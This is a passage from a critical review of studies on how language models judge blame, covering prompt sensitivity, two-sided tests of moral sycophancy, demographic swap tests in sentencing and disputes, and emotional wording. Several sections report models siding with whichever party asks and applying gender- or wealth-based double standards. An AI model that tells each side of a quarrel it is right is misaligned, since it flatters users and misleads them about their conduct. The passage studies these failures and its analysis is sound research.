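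The rest must come from something that both rewrites changed. Both removed the forum's slang and any mention of Reddit. These cues may lead a model to imitate the forum's verdicts, most of which favour the narrator. The instructions also changed. For the original posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the models to evaluate a post from the forum and choose one of the forum's abbreviations, but for the rewritten posts they asked about an "ethical dilemma" and offered plainer labels such as "InTheWrong". The new instructions could have changed the verdicts even if the stories had stayed the same.

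The third-person versions changed even more. Gemini had instructions to use "clear and neutral language", which would remove much of the narrator's emotion, and to refer to people by roles such as "their partner", which can hide the partner's gender.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts, covering every kind of alteration, and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. They were much less reliable at spotting smaller changes. One reported unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in eight, and their rate of agreement implies that only one post was on both lists. The 24.3% figure therefore shows that models are sensitive to a combination of changes that most readers would consider superficial, but the effect can't be attributed to the narrator's voice.

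### How the question is put

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while leaving the story alone. Their standard prompt requested a verdict followed by an explanation. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%, with a range from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. (The instructions in the system prompt were also shorter and worded a little differently, so their position may not be the only cause.)

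Verdicts changed most when models received the post with no instructions. In a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdicts under the standard prompt and 9.2% with no instructions. About a fifth of the replies without instructions gave no verdict, although the posts asked for one. Models tended to reassure the narrator and offer practical advice.

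Another model classified the verdicts in these free-form replies, but it agreed with two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. In a test set, it chose "no verdict" for 40% of the replies, while the humans chose it for 15% to 19%. Some of the missing blame may be gentle criticism that the classifier overlooked, but this probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Even if every reply marked "no verdict" had blamed the narrator, the blame rate would be only about 30%. The classifier was also much more reliable at judging whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, and by that measure, removing the instructions cleared the narrator 775 times and led to blame only 100 times.

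Someone who pastes an account of a quarrel into a chat may therefore get a much kinder answer than the same model gives in an experiment that requires a verdict. Studies that always require a verdict could miss much of the leniency that users receive.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further and conclude that prompt format matters more than any change to the story, but their samples don't support a direct comparison. They tested format on 1,200 posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one in half of them, and those verdicts are the least stable. They tested rewording on all the posts, most of which had received the most stable verdict, that the other party was to blame. Format would therefore seem to matter more even if both changes had the same effect on any given post.

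The same problem affects their result for reasoning models. Four of these, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the balanced sample. That is slightly below the 22% to 28% for ordinary models under different structured prompts, which were tested on similar cases. It is above the 12.4% for altered stories, but the cases in that comparison were not similar. Reasoning models were not clearly steadier than ordinary ones, and there is no evidence that they were less steady.

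Their written reasoning suggests why it helped so little. When the models rechecked their conclusions under all three prompt formats, their verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. Difficult cases probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, and the extra thought doesn't seem to settle them.

### Telling both sides that they are right

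A model that clears a narrator may be lenient about that particular conflict, or it may clear anyone who asks. To tell these apart, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same conflicts from both sides. It took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the narrator and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the point of view of the other party, whom the forum considered at fault. Models could answer only YTA or NTA. The paper counts clearing both narrators as moral sycophancy, which means siding with whoever is asking. Across 11 models, this happened in 48% of pairs.

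This design improves on comparing models with the top comment, because it doesn't depend on the forum's values. Suppose Ana and Ben have quarrelled, and each asks the model, "Am I at fault?" There are four possible views of the quarrel:

| Who is at fault | Consistent answer to Ana | Consistent answer to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana only | Yes | No |
| Ben only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

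If at least one of them is at fault, a model that clears both has made a mistake, whichever of the first three rows is correct. On the forum, NTA means that the other party is to blame. A model that tells both Ana and Ben "NTA" therefore clears and blames each of them, so its answers contradict each other whatever the right verdict is.

The fourth row is a weak point if a model uses NTA to mean only "you did nothing wrong". It is then consistent to judge that nobody is at fault, and the two labels allow no other way to express that judgment. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing conflicts in which the forum had picked a side, but some reasonable judges will still think neither party did wrong.

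The two posts in a pair can also be about different acts. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing", and the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o cleared them both. That judgment seems hard to defend because the insult was the daughter's reason for refusing, but in other pairs a judge might excuse both acts without contradiction.

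The rewrites also may not describe the same conflict. Wang audited the pairs in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the worst thing the wrongdoer did, the model may be right to clear that narrator based on the story it received. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate of moral sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found a lower rate for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 (49%) than for DeepSeek V3 (66%). Extra reasoning may therefore do more for consistency between the two sides than it did for consistency between prompt formats, though this comparison covers only two models.

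Even a faithful rewrite changes the evidence, because a wrongdoer telling his own story will naturally give his reasons, and those can bear on blame. Each verdict may therefore be sensible given the account it was based on. Cheng and colleagues write that people would endorse only one side. That is surely true of someone who reads both accounts, but it is less obvious for two people who each hear one side. Those two people are the right comparison for a model that never sees the two posts together.

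### Chat products and programming interfaces

Researchers usually access models through an API, which lets software send requests directly. Most people use a chat product such as ChatGPT, where the company may add its own system prompt, safety filters and memory. For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of the *ELEPHANT* pairs to four models through both APIs and chat products in spring 2026.

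| Model | Both sides cleared, API | Both sides cleared, chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The rate roughly doubled in the chat versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, rose by 16 points for Claude, and fell by almost half for DeepSeek. Chance isn't a plausible explanation, because Klem and Peters submitted every post to the chat products three times and 91.4% of the pairs got the same classification each time.

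In one of their examples, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother left "to get drinks at a sports bar" without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The rewrite replaces a mildly damaging detail with a sympathetic one. Many people might also think it's fair for a teenager to be annoyed about dinner and for a mother to have an evening out, which puts this pair in the fourth row of the table.

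Nobody outside the companies knows which part of the chat products causes the difference. Klem and Peters suggest that the products' hidden instructions encourage warmth, and that warmth leads to agreement. For DeepSeek, they suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may favour consistent judgments. That seems weak, because DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82% of pairs through the API. A difference in DeepSeek's system prompt would be a simpler explanation, although the study can't confirm that either.

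Through the API, three of these four models did much better than the 48% average for the older models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The chat products, which most people use when they ask about a quarrel, show much less improvement, so a reader who saw only the API figures might overestimate how far developers had solved the problem.

### When the habit appears in training

After building a base model, developers usually tune it on examples of good replies to instructions. They then often add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies where one is marked as better. Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

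In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. SmolLM3, a small open model, cleared both sides in 71.0% of the *ELEPHANT* pairs after tuning on example replies, 47.0% after preference training, and 60.5% in its finished form. For OLMo 3, another open model, the rates at the same stages were 81.1%, 87.6% and 87.5%. Both models already cleared both sides in most pairs before preference training began.

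It is harder to say whether the example replies created it. The base model of OLMo 3 cleared both sides in 98.6% of pairs and that of SmolLM3 in 0.1%, but only because each gave nearly the same label to every post. The test is also flawed because a model that answered NTA at random 70% of the time would clear both sides in 49% of pairs without responding to either story. A high score therefore needs a check that the model can give the other answer when the facts call for it, like Chun and Elkins's positive control.

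These models are small, with three to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so preferences could have shaped the smaller models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out, but they do show that removing preference training alone would probably not remove the habit.

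### The asker and the account

The *ELEPHANT* pairs change both which party is the user and which party's account the model reads. Isley and colleagues separated these by keeping the narrator's account and changing it only from first to third person. They took 200 posts in which the forum had blamed the narrator and wrote a second version of each that called the narrator "Person A". Another model then compared the replies to the two versions. A pair scored 1 if the first-person reply was softer on the narrator, 0 if the third-person reply was softer, and 0.5 if both reached the same conclusion.

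An average of 0.5 means that replies favoured the user as often as they went the other way. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56, so its replies favoured the user 12 percentage points more often than they went the other way.

This doesn't contradict the 24.3% flip rate that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in this score. It also fits the results of Klem and Peters, who tested slightly earlier models from the same companies. Isley and colleagues' third-person versions kept whatever slant the narrator had given the story, so a model could show no favour to its user and still side with whoever chose the facts. If that is what newer models do, the main risk in asking them about a quarrel is that the account is one-sided, and rewriting it in the third person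 won't help much.

Isley and colleagues also criticise the other measures in *ELEPHANT*, which score a reply as sycophantic if it validates the user's feelings or gives advice indirectly. When they rewrote blunt human comments to be more understanding, the sycophancy scores rose sharply, even though 98% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. A reply such as "I can see why you were upset, but you were wrong" disagrees tactfully, but a measure of tone can score it as sycophantic. The criticism doesn't apply to the two-sided test, which counts only verdicts.

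Telling a model to change its tone can also change its verdict, though. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive to the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. This fits Klem and Peters's suggestion about warm instructions in chat products, although nobody has tested it on those products directly. The shift almost disappeared when the models reached a judgment first and then rewrote their reply to be more understanding without changing the conclusion. Claude scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50, and both still sounded much more sympathetic than before.

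## Changing who the victim and the accused are

A swap test changes one attribute of one party, such as the defendant's savings or the victim's gender, and keeps the rest of the case the same. For example, a swap could replace the coat's owner in Dana's story with an 80-year-old widow. The attribute has had an effect if a model's answers change more often than when it is given the same text twice, or if the changes mostly go in one direction. That effect is a bias if the attribute should not have mattered.

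### Attributes that can matter

A victim's vulnerability is the clearest example of an attribute that can legitimately affect a judgment, as it does under the English guideline on theft. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had to identify such exceptions for 65 attributes of Chinese criminal cases. They varied the victim's age only between 18 and 59, because Chinese sentencing guidance allows heavier penalties for killing children or elderly people. They kept defendants' ages between 18 and 74 for a similar reason. When they varied a defendant's occupation, they left out bribery and other crimes by officials, where the job is part of the offence.

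The table applies the four questions to the attributes that experimenters swap most often.

| Attribute | When it can matter | When it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's age or frailty | The offender exploited it, or it made the harm worse | The victim is an ordinary adult of 30 in one version and 50 in the other |
| Defendant's age | The defendant is a child or very old | Most cases between those limits |
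| Defendant's wealth | It suggests a motive, or the court is setting a fine | The offence had nothing to do with money |
| Defendant's occupation | The offender abused a position of trust | The job had no connection with the offence |
| Gender of either party | It bears on a disputed fact, such as how threatening someone seemed | The same words and acts had the same consequences |
| Race, ethnicity or religion | Only through a further fact, such as an attack motivated by hatred of the group | As a reason in itself |
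| Identity of the judge or prosecutor | Never | Always |

Race has no independent effect on any of these decisions, even though the victim's race is closely linked to death sentences in Georgia.

### Sixty-five attributes of a Chinese criminal case

Hu and colleagues built their dataset, JudiFair, from 1,100 real Chinese judgments. They added or replaced one sentence at a time. For example, one version included "Defendant has no savings" and another gave the defendant a million yuan in savings. Other sentences covered the defendant's religion, the judge's sexual orientation and whether the court broadcast the trial online. This produced 177,100 versions of the case facts. The researchers prompted each model to act as a Chinese judge, give the defendant's sentence in months, and assume that any sentencing factor the case didn't mention, such as remorse, did not exist.

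To measure the effect of an attribute, Hu and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

ln(months + 1) = a · (attribute) + (baseline for that judgment) + error

The baseline accounts for everything else about the case, so *a* reflects only differences between versions of the same judgment. If *a* is 0.05, a 40-month sentence becomes about 42 months.

At a temperature of zero, changing an attribute changed the sentence in over 15% of judgments on average. The rates for the 15 models in the main analysis range from 7.5% to 58.8%, with a median of 17%. Their simple average is closer to 21% because two models changed their sentence more than half the time.

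These rates have no baseline showing how often judgments change by chance, and randomness clearly contributes to them at higher temperatures. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B rose from 14% to 60% with the same swaps. The number of attribute values with a significant effect on that model fell from 30 to 12. The added randomness changed more judgments but made any consistent direction harder to detect.

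The count of significant effects is better evidence of bias. Hu and colleagues tested 96 attribute values and counted an effect as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, so about ten should pass by chance. The 15 models had between 12 and 39 significant effects, and for 14 of them the excess was too large to attribute to chance. This calculation treats the 96 tests as independent, but they aren't quite, because they reuse the same judgments. That could matter for a model with 19 significant effects, but probably not for Phi 4, which had 39.

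The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. But Hu and colleagues had already removed the ages that carry legal weight, so the age result shows only that models treat adult victims of different ages alike. The sentences about wealth describe the defendant as either penniless or comfortably off, and the study doesn't list any offences for which it left them out. In a theft case, poverty is evidence about motive, much like Dana's rent deadline. Some of the wealth effect could therefore be a response to a relevant fact, though that wouldn't explain an effect in an assault case.

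Two of the other attributes that most often had an effect, the level of the court and whether the authorities had restricted the defendant's freedom before trial, also carry information. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, and a restriction may suggest that the authorities thought the defendant dangerous. The effects of the judge's characteristics are much harder to defend. The wording may contribute to them, though, because Chinese judgments don't normally mention a judge's sexual orientation, and a model could take its inclusion as a hint that it matters.

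Models were generally more lenient towards women when gender had a significant effect, and they tended to be harsher on people from rural areas when household registration did. Earlier research had found both patterns in real courts. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to have more significant biases, so some may have learned the courts' biases along with their sentencing. But none had learned the sentencing well, with an average error of about 65 months.

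A count of significant effects doesn't show how large they are. With around a thousand judgments for most attributes, a difference of a few weeks could be significant. The models are also old, released between January 2024 and January 2025, and most are small or medium-sized. Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer models were fairer, but one year is too short to predict how models from late 2026 would behave.

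### Newer swap tests

More recent models have done better on simple swaps of name and race. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, invented cases in ten areas such as lending, hiring and sentencing. Identity swaps, such as replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington", changed 2.2% of decisions, fewer than the roughly 5% that changed when only punctuation or a single synonym was altered. The few decisions that changed with identity could still favour one group.

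Changing prestige, such as by attributing a finding to a community college instead of Harvard, had more effect. These swaps changed 5.8% of decisions overall and 22.6% in finance. In criminal justice they changed 2.8%, or about three decisions out of 110. The total was this small because each model saw only ten cases for each area and type of swap.

This result doesn't contradict JudiFair. Basu and Chakraborty had models choose from a short list of options, so a sentence that grew by two months would not count as a change, while JudiFair counts any difference in months. Invented cases may also be easier to judge consistently. When Basu and Chakraborty built cases from the charges, ages and records of real defendants, GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often than the 11 models had on the invented cases.

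They also tried having the model extract the facts and a fixed program make the decision. Flip rates fell in seven of nine models, which fits Chun and Elkins's finding that sympathy has little influence under an explicit rule. But GPT-5.2's rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently when the name changed, which a fixed rule can't correct.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) showed six models pairs of matched people and asked either what was likely to happen to them or what should happen. In criminal justice, the models gave both defendants the same outcome 58 percentage points more often, on average, when deciding what should happen than when predicting what would. When deciding, no model treated defendants differently because of age. Predicting unequal treatment isn't itself unfair, since real courts may well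 treat the two defendants unequally.

A model can more easily treat two defendants equally when it sees them side by side than when it judges each in a separate case, as courts do, because it can recognise that the comparison is a test for bias. Sun and colleagues' results for the defendant's occupation suggest that a side-by-side result may not even predict the direction of bias in separate judgments.

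In hiring and housing, where the prompt told the models to choose one candidate, all six also tended to choose whoever was listed first. The main runs always listed the more privileged candidate first, so this tendency looked like a preference for privilege. When Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order and averaged the results, every model tended to choose the less privileged candidate in hiring. They add that equal treatment is a contested standard, because some theories of justice favour the disadvantaged candidate when two are otherwise equal. That argument seems much stronger for hiring than for prison sentencing.

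An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared emergency calls that described the suspect as a Black man with calls that gave no race. Across 11 models, three of the five situations showed no overall effect. The description slightly raised the response to a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar when the call was in English. When a caller reported that a man was following them home, the description lowered the response in 7 of the 11 models. These differences may not come from race alone, because the calls that mentioned race also gave police more information for finding the suspect. Comparing a Black suspect with a white one would remove that problem.

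Besides chatbots, researchers have tested a model trained on court records to predict what happens in a case. In *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), changing the defendant's race moved the predicted probabilities by 0.09 percentage points on average, while changing the number of earlier cases moved them by 0.32 points. Both effects are tiny. Because the model is trained to imitate past decisions, any effect of race is evidence about the courts as much as about the model.

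### A woman on either side of a quarrel

Gender produces a clearer pattern in everyday disputes, where no statute defines fault. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, each about a conflict between two people. GPT-4o rewrote every post in four versions, one for each combination of the narrator's and the other party's gender. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

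| Model | Verdicts changed | Share of changes favouring women | Odds of blame with a female narrator | Odds of blame with a female opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 52% lower | 8.1 times as high |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 35% lower | 9.2 times as high |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 6.3% | 64% | 26% lower | 3.5 times as high |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 9% lower | 2.7 times as high |

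All four models blamed female narrators less than male ones, and blamed narrators of either gender much more when the other party was a woman. In one post, the narrator refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will justify the rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman. Llama wrote that he had prioritized his "own financial concerns over [his] girlfriend's educational goals and aspirations".

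The large odds ratios make this effect seem more common than it is, because the verdict on most posts is not close. If GPT-5 mini has a 1% chance of blaming a narrator, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises it only to about 8.5%. A 30% chance rises to about 80%. Across all posts, the flips in Sharma and colleagues' data imply that a female opponent raised the rate of blame by no more than about ten percentage points in any model.

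On their own, the flip rates for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are not evidence that changing gender affects their verdicts. When GPT-5 mini judged the same text repeatedly, 90% to 93% of its verdicts matched the majority verdict. Any two runs would therefore disagree roughly 10% to 20% of the time, so chance alone could account for the 10.7% of verdicts that flipped when gender changed. DeepSeek-R1's figures are similar. However, chance flips should favour men as often as women, and nearly three-quarters of GPT-5 mini's favoured women. With almost 5,000 flips, that imbalance is too large to be due to chance.

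On the scale of the regression, the opponent effect was between 3 and 11 times as large as the narrator effect. A tendency to go easy on whichever woman is being judged would explain only the narrator effect, since the models were never asked to judge the opponent. A general reluctance to blame women would produce both effects, because clearing the narrator on the forum means blaming the other party, but the two effects should then be similar in size.

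Part of that difference may come from how people write about themselves. A narrator says "I" throughout and may mention her gender once, while the opponent is "she" or "her" in almost every sentence. A model could easily give less weight to a gender mentioned only once. Retelling the same posts in the third person, with gendered pronouns for both parties, would test this.

Replacing a man's boyfriend with a girlfriend also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, which complicates the comparison. When Sharma and colleagues looked only at the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance, a female opponent still raised the odds of blame by two to four times. A female narrator still lowered them in three models, though the result for Qwen-32B could have been due to chance. The effect therefore persists outside romantic relationships but is smaller.

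Sharma and colleagues also asked the models to rate the opponent in 15% of the posts on ten-point scales. Changing the opponent to a woman raised ratings of how much sympathy she deserved by 0.42 to 0.50 points and of how much harm she had suffered by 0.29 to 0.47, and lowered ratings of her responsibility for the conflict. Three of the four models were more likely to switch to blaming the narrator on posts where their ratings of the opponent's sympathy, harm and reasonableness rose more.

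This is close to the placebo test that Dafoe and colleagues recommend, and the models failed it. They inferred different facts from the same events, so the change in blame may be partly a response to harm they assumed, and not to sympathy alone. But a refusal to move house doesn't hurt a girlfriend more than a boyfriend, and a model that assumes it does is still biased, only in its estimate of harm. The ratings also can't show whether the harm estimate or the blame came first, because a model that already tends to blame the narrator might rate the opponent's harm higher to match.

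A swap test can show that a model applied two standards, but not which one it should have applied. The forum was more likely to have blamed the narrator in posts where the models did so only when the opponent was a woman. For Llama, the forum had blamed the narrator in 44% of these posts, compared with 17% of the posts whose verdict didn't change. In many of these cases, then, the harsher verdict agreed with the forum's, and the mistake may have been to let the narrator off when the opponent was a man.

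### The virtuous victim

Being wronged can also improve a person's reputation. In one experiment in *Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021), people read about Sarah, a student who invites classmates over to study and lends one of them her iPad. Half of the participants read only this, while the others also read that the classmate later broke in and stole the iPad. People rated Sarah as more moral in the second version, even though she did the same things in both.

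Jordan and Kouchaki ran 17 experiments with 9,676 participants. Across six stories, participants rated victims half a point higher for morality on a nine-point scale, a fairly small effect (d of roughly 0.3). The increase was about one point for a woman raped by an acquaintance. There was no reliable effect for a woman whose partner at a party ignored her request to stop. Neither the victim's gender nor whether the victim was Black or white made a detectable difference.

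Pity doesn't seem to explain why people see victims of wrongdoing as more moral, because they did not see victims of accidents in the same way. Jordan and Kouchaki think that admiring a victim motivates people to help her and punish whoever wronged her. To test this, they asked people to imagine having publicly defended their firm's brainstorming system, so that making a fuss about a stolen idea would embarrass them. These people did not see the victim as more moral, although a follow-up study found that people in that position still regarded the person as a victim.

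A victim's character matters for blame if wronging a more admirable person makes the offender seem to deserve more punishment, which even the reasoning in *Payne* would not justify. In another experiment, every participant read about the same stolen idea, but some first read that the victim was especially generous and kind. That description raised their rating of her morality by 3.55 points, their willingness to help her by 3.02 and their willingness to punish the thief by only 0.56. If the relationship is proportional, the half point that being wronged adds to a victim's moral rating would raise willingness to punish by less than a tenth of a point.

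Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models a similar story, in which a classmate borrows Lucia's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. All five rated Lucia as more moral when she was a victim. The increase was 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 for the instant version of ChatGPT 5, 1.4 for its thinking version and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five increases equal or exceed the human average.

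Each figure averages only ten runs on a single story, so the ranking of the models means little. The agreement among all five is more informative. But Liu asked about Lucia's character and trustworthiness, not about how much to blame or punish the classmate. If judgments of character and punishment are as weakly linked in models as they are in people, even Gemini's 1.9 points would make little difference to the punishment.

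Liu also tested whether a sexual assault victim's earlier consent lowered her ratings, as it does when people do the rating, and concluded that it did not. The evidence for this is thin. Two of the models gave the woman the maximum score of nine even in the version where nothing happened to her, so their ratings could not rise. Others refused to answer one or both of the assault versions.

### The status of the accused

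The halo effect is the tendency for one good quality to improve people's judgment of unrelated ones. It would predict lenient treatment for respected defendants, and in Mazzella and Feingold's review of mock juries, defendants of high social status did somewhat better on average. In the human studies that Liu used for comparison, however, people gave defendants in prestigious jobs sentences about eight months longer, and awarded three times as much compensation against prestigious companies in discrimination cases.

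The models were also harsher on the prestigious company, though mostly by a smaller margin. They awarded about one and a half to three times as much against it as against an ordinary company accused of the same conduct. The pattern nearly vanished with individuals. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year more than a receptionist for embezzling the same amount from patients. The other three models that answered gave the two sentences within three months of each other, with some harsher on the doctor and some on the receptionist.

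Both comparisons may change more than status. A prestigious firm may pay higher salaries, so its employees may have lost more, and a larger award may be necessary to deter a richer company. Patients usually trust a doctor more than a receptionist, and abusing that trust can make the offence worse, so DeepSeek's extra year could be partly justified. Such differences may also explain why people are harsher on high-status offenders in some studies and more lenient in others.

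Liu's third test changed the status of a witness. An expert from Yale or Ohio State testified about whether a defendant was mentally fit to stand trial, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. Changing the university shifted the models' ratings by 0.1 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 points for people. This fits Basu and Chakraborty's finding that prestige rarely flipped models' judgments in criminal justice.

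### One named child or millions

People may respond more strongly to one person they can picture than to a large group of people. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In the best-known experiment, by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave more money after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than after reading statistics about food shortages affecting millions.

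The identifiable victim effect has proved weaker than its reputation suggests. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 41 results that found an average effect of d = 0.10 for a single identified victim and almost none for identified groups. A large preregistered replication by Maier and colleagues then found no effect on hypothetical donations. Their reanalysis of the earlier research suggested that journals may have published positive results more readily than negative ones.

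Raiyan ran ten experiments on 16 models, with 51,955 usable answers in total. In the basic version, which accounts for 3,726 of them, each model had five dollars and decided how much to give. The average was $4.06 for the named child and $3.79 for the statistical victims, a d of 0.22. That is about twice the human average, but it conceals enormous disagreement:

| Model | Named child | Statistical victims | d |
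|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

When each of the 16 models counts as one observation, the average d is about 0.37, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that some models strongly favour the named child, but not that language models in general do.

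Raiyan attributes the large effects to instruction tuning, citing the two versions of Llama 3 70B. But their dollar gaps are nearly the same, at $0.99 and $0.86. The tuned model's effect size (d) is three times as large mainly because its answers varied less, so this pair is weak evidence that tuning made the model more sentimental.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the effect from d = 0.15 to d = 0.41. Donations to the named child rose by 26 cents, while those to the statistical victims hardly changed. Raiyan suggests that each sentence of sympathetic reasoning leads to another, but did not analyse the reasoning to check. When the prompt asked the models to consider lives saved per dollar, the difference between the two causes disappeared (d = −0.05).

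Some models that reason before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, reversed the effect, but others, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, strongly favoured the child (d of 1.00 and 1.55). Explaining the bias to the models didn't reduce it. They gave the named child as much as before and the statistical victims 18 cents less. In people, Small and her colleagues found that a similar explanation reduced giving to the named child without raising it for the statistical victims.

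One of the ten experiments swapped the victim's origin. Named victims from places such as the United States received an average of $4.08, and those from sub-Saharan Africa $3.80. The gap came largely from one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 and $2.76. Another experiment added details about the person one at a time. Saying that the person was a seven-year-old child raised donations by 38 cents, more than any other step, while adding the child's gender, name and location lowered them again. Young age is a sign of vulnerability, so the increase may have been a response to need rather than to a familiar name.

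These results all concern donations, and a model can give more to Rokia without blaming anyone for her hunger. A criminal case has an accused, and the victim is usually identified in every version, so the contrast between one person and a statistic rarely arises. It could arise in a large fraud, where a prosecutor might describe one ruined pensioner or cite a total of 3,000 emptied accounts. Researchers could test whether the effect extends to punishment by giving a model both versions, with the same losses and the same defendant, and asking it to sentence the defendant in each.

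## Emotional wording and induced mood

A victim's name, age and home may arouse compassion, but they also tell the reader who was hurt. Other experiments vary the emotion itself, adding it to the case, the description of the person asking, an unrelated story, or the model's internal processing. The less the emotion has to do with the case, the harder it is to justify a change of verdict.

### Emotion inside the dilemma

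Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a set of 302 short dilemmas called Contextual MoralChoice. Each has two options, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". In one, a gang is holding a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three altered versions of each dilemma, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The hostage dilemma has all three:

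- Consequences: killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang".
- Emotion: the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help" are audible on a recording.
- Relationship: the hostages are "your family".

Twenty-two models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options. Sauter and Schirmer measured how much each addition raised the chance that a model would choose the rule-breaking option. They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma.

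| Addition | Average rise, 22 models | Average rise, people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | About 10 points | 8.3 points (4 to 13) |
| Emotion | About 6 points | 10.5 points (4 to 18) |
| Relationship | About 5 points | 12.2 points (5 to 19) |

(The middle column combines the separate averages that Sauter and Schirmer give for open and closed models, on the 108 dilemmas with all three additions.)

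Models responded most to consequences, while people seemed to respond most to relationships and then to emotion. The ranking for models is fairly certain, although a few, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to emotion and relationships. The ranking for people is much less certain because the three intervals overlap almost completely. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured the emotional versions, and most were Europeans under 35.

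Models and people can also differ in which dilemmas emotional wording affects most, even if their average shifts are similar. Sauter and Schirmer checked whether the emotional additions that moved people most also moved each model most. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only two of the 22 models reached that level, GPT-4o Mini (0.50) and OpenHermes, a small open model (0.61). GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.11.

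People and models responded differently to added wording in some dilemmas. Adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" to a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user completely reversed the choice of some GPT and Claude models. Describing a patient's agony in a dilemma about assisted death swayed people but hardly affected most models, perhaps because of their safety training. When a soldier was explicitly ordered to stand down while civilians were in danger, every kind of addition changed people's judgments a lot but models' judgments very little. This last result fits Chun and Elkins's finding that hardship stories have little effect on a model that has a rule to apply.

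All three additions are somewhat relevant. The gang's further crimes are a new fact. The screams are weaker evidence, since anyone would assume that hostages are frightened, but their terror is a harm that a rescue would end. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, so making the hostages the reader's family is relevant even though it adds no harm. A shift of five or ten points on a hard dilemma is therefore not obviously a mistake.

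The experiment also tested which act models choose, not how much they blame someone who chose it. A model that is more willing to kill the gang's leader when the scenario includes the screams might also be more willing to forgive a man who did so, but Sauter and Schirmer did not test this.

### The mood of the person asking

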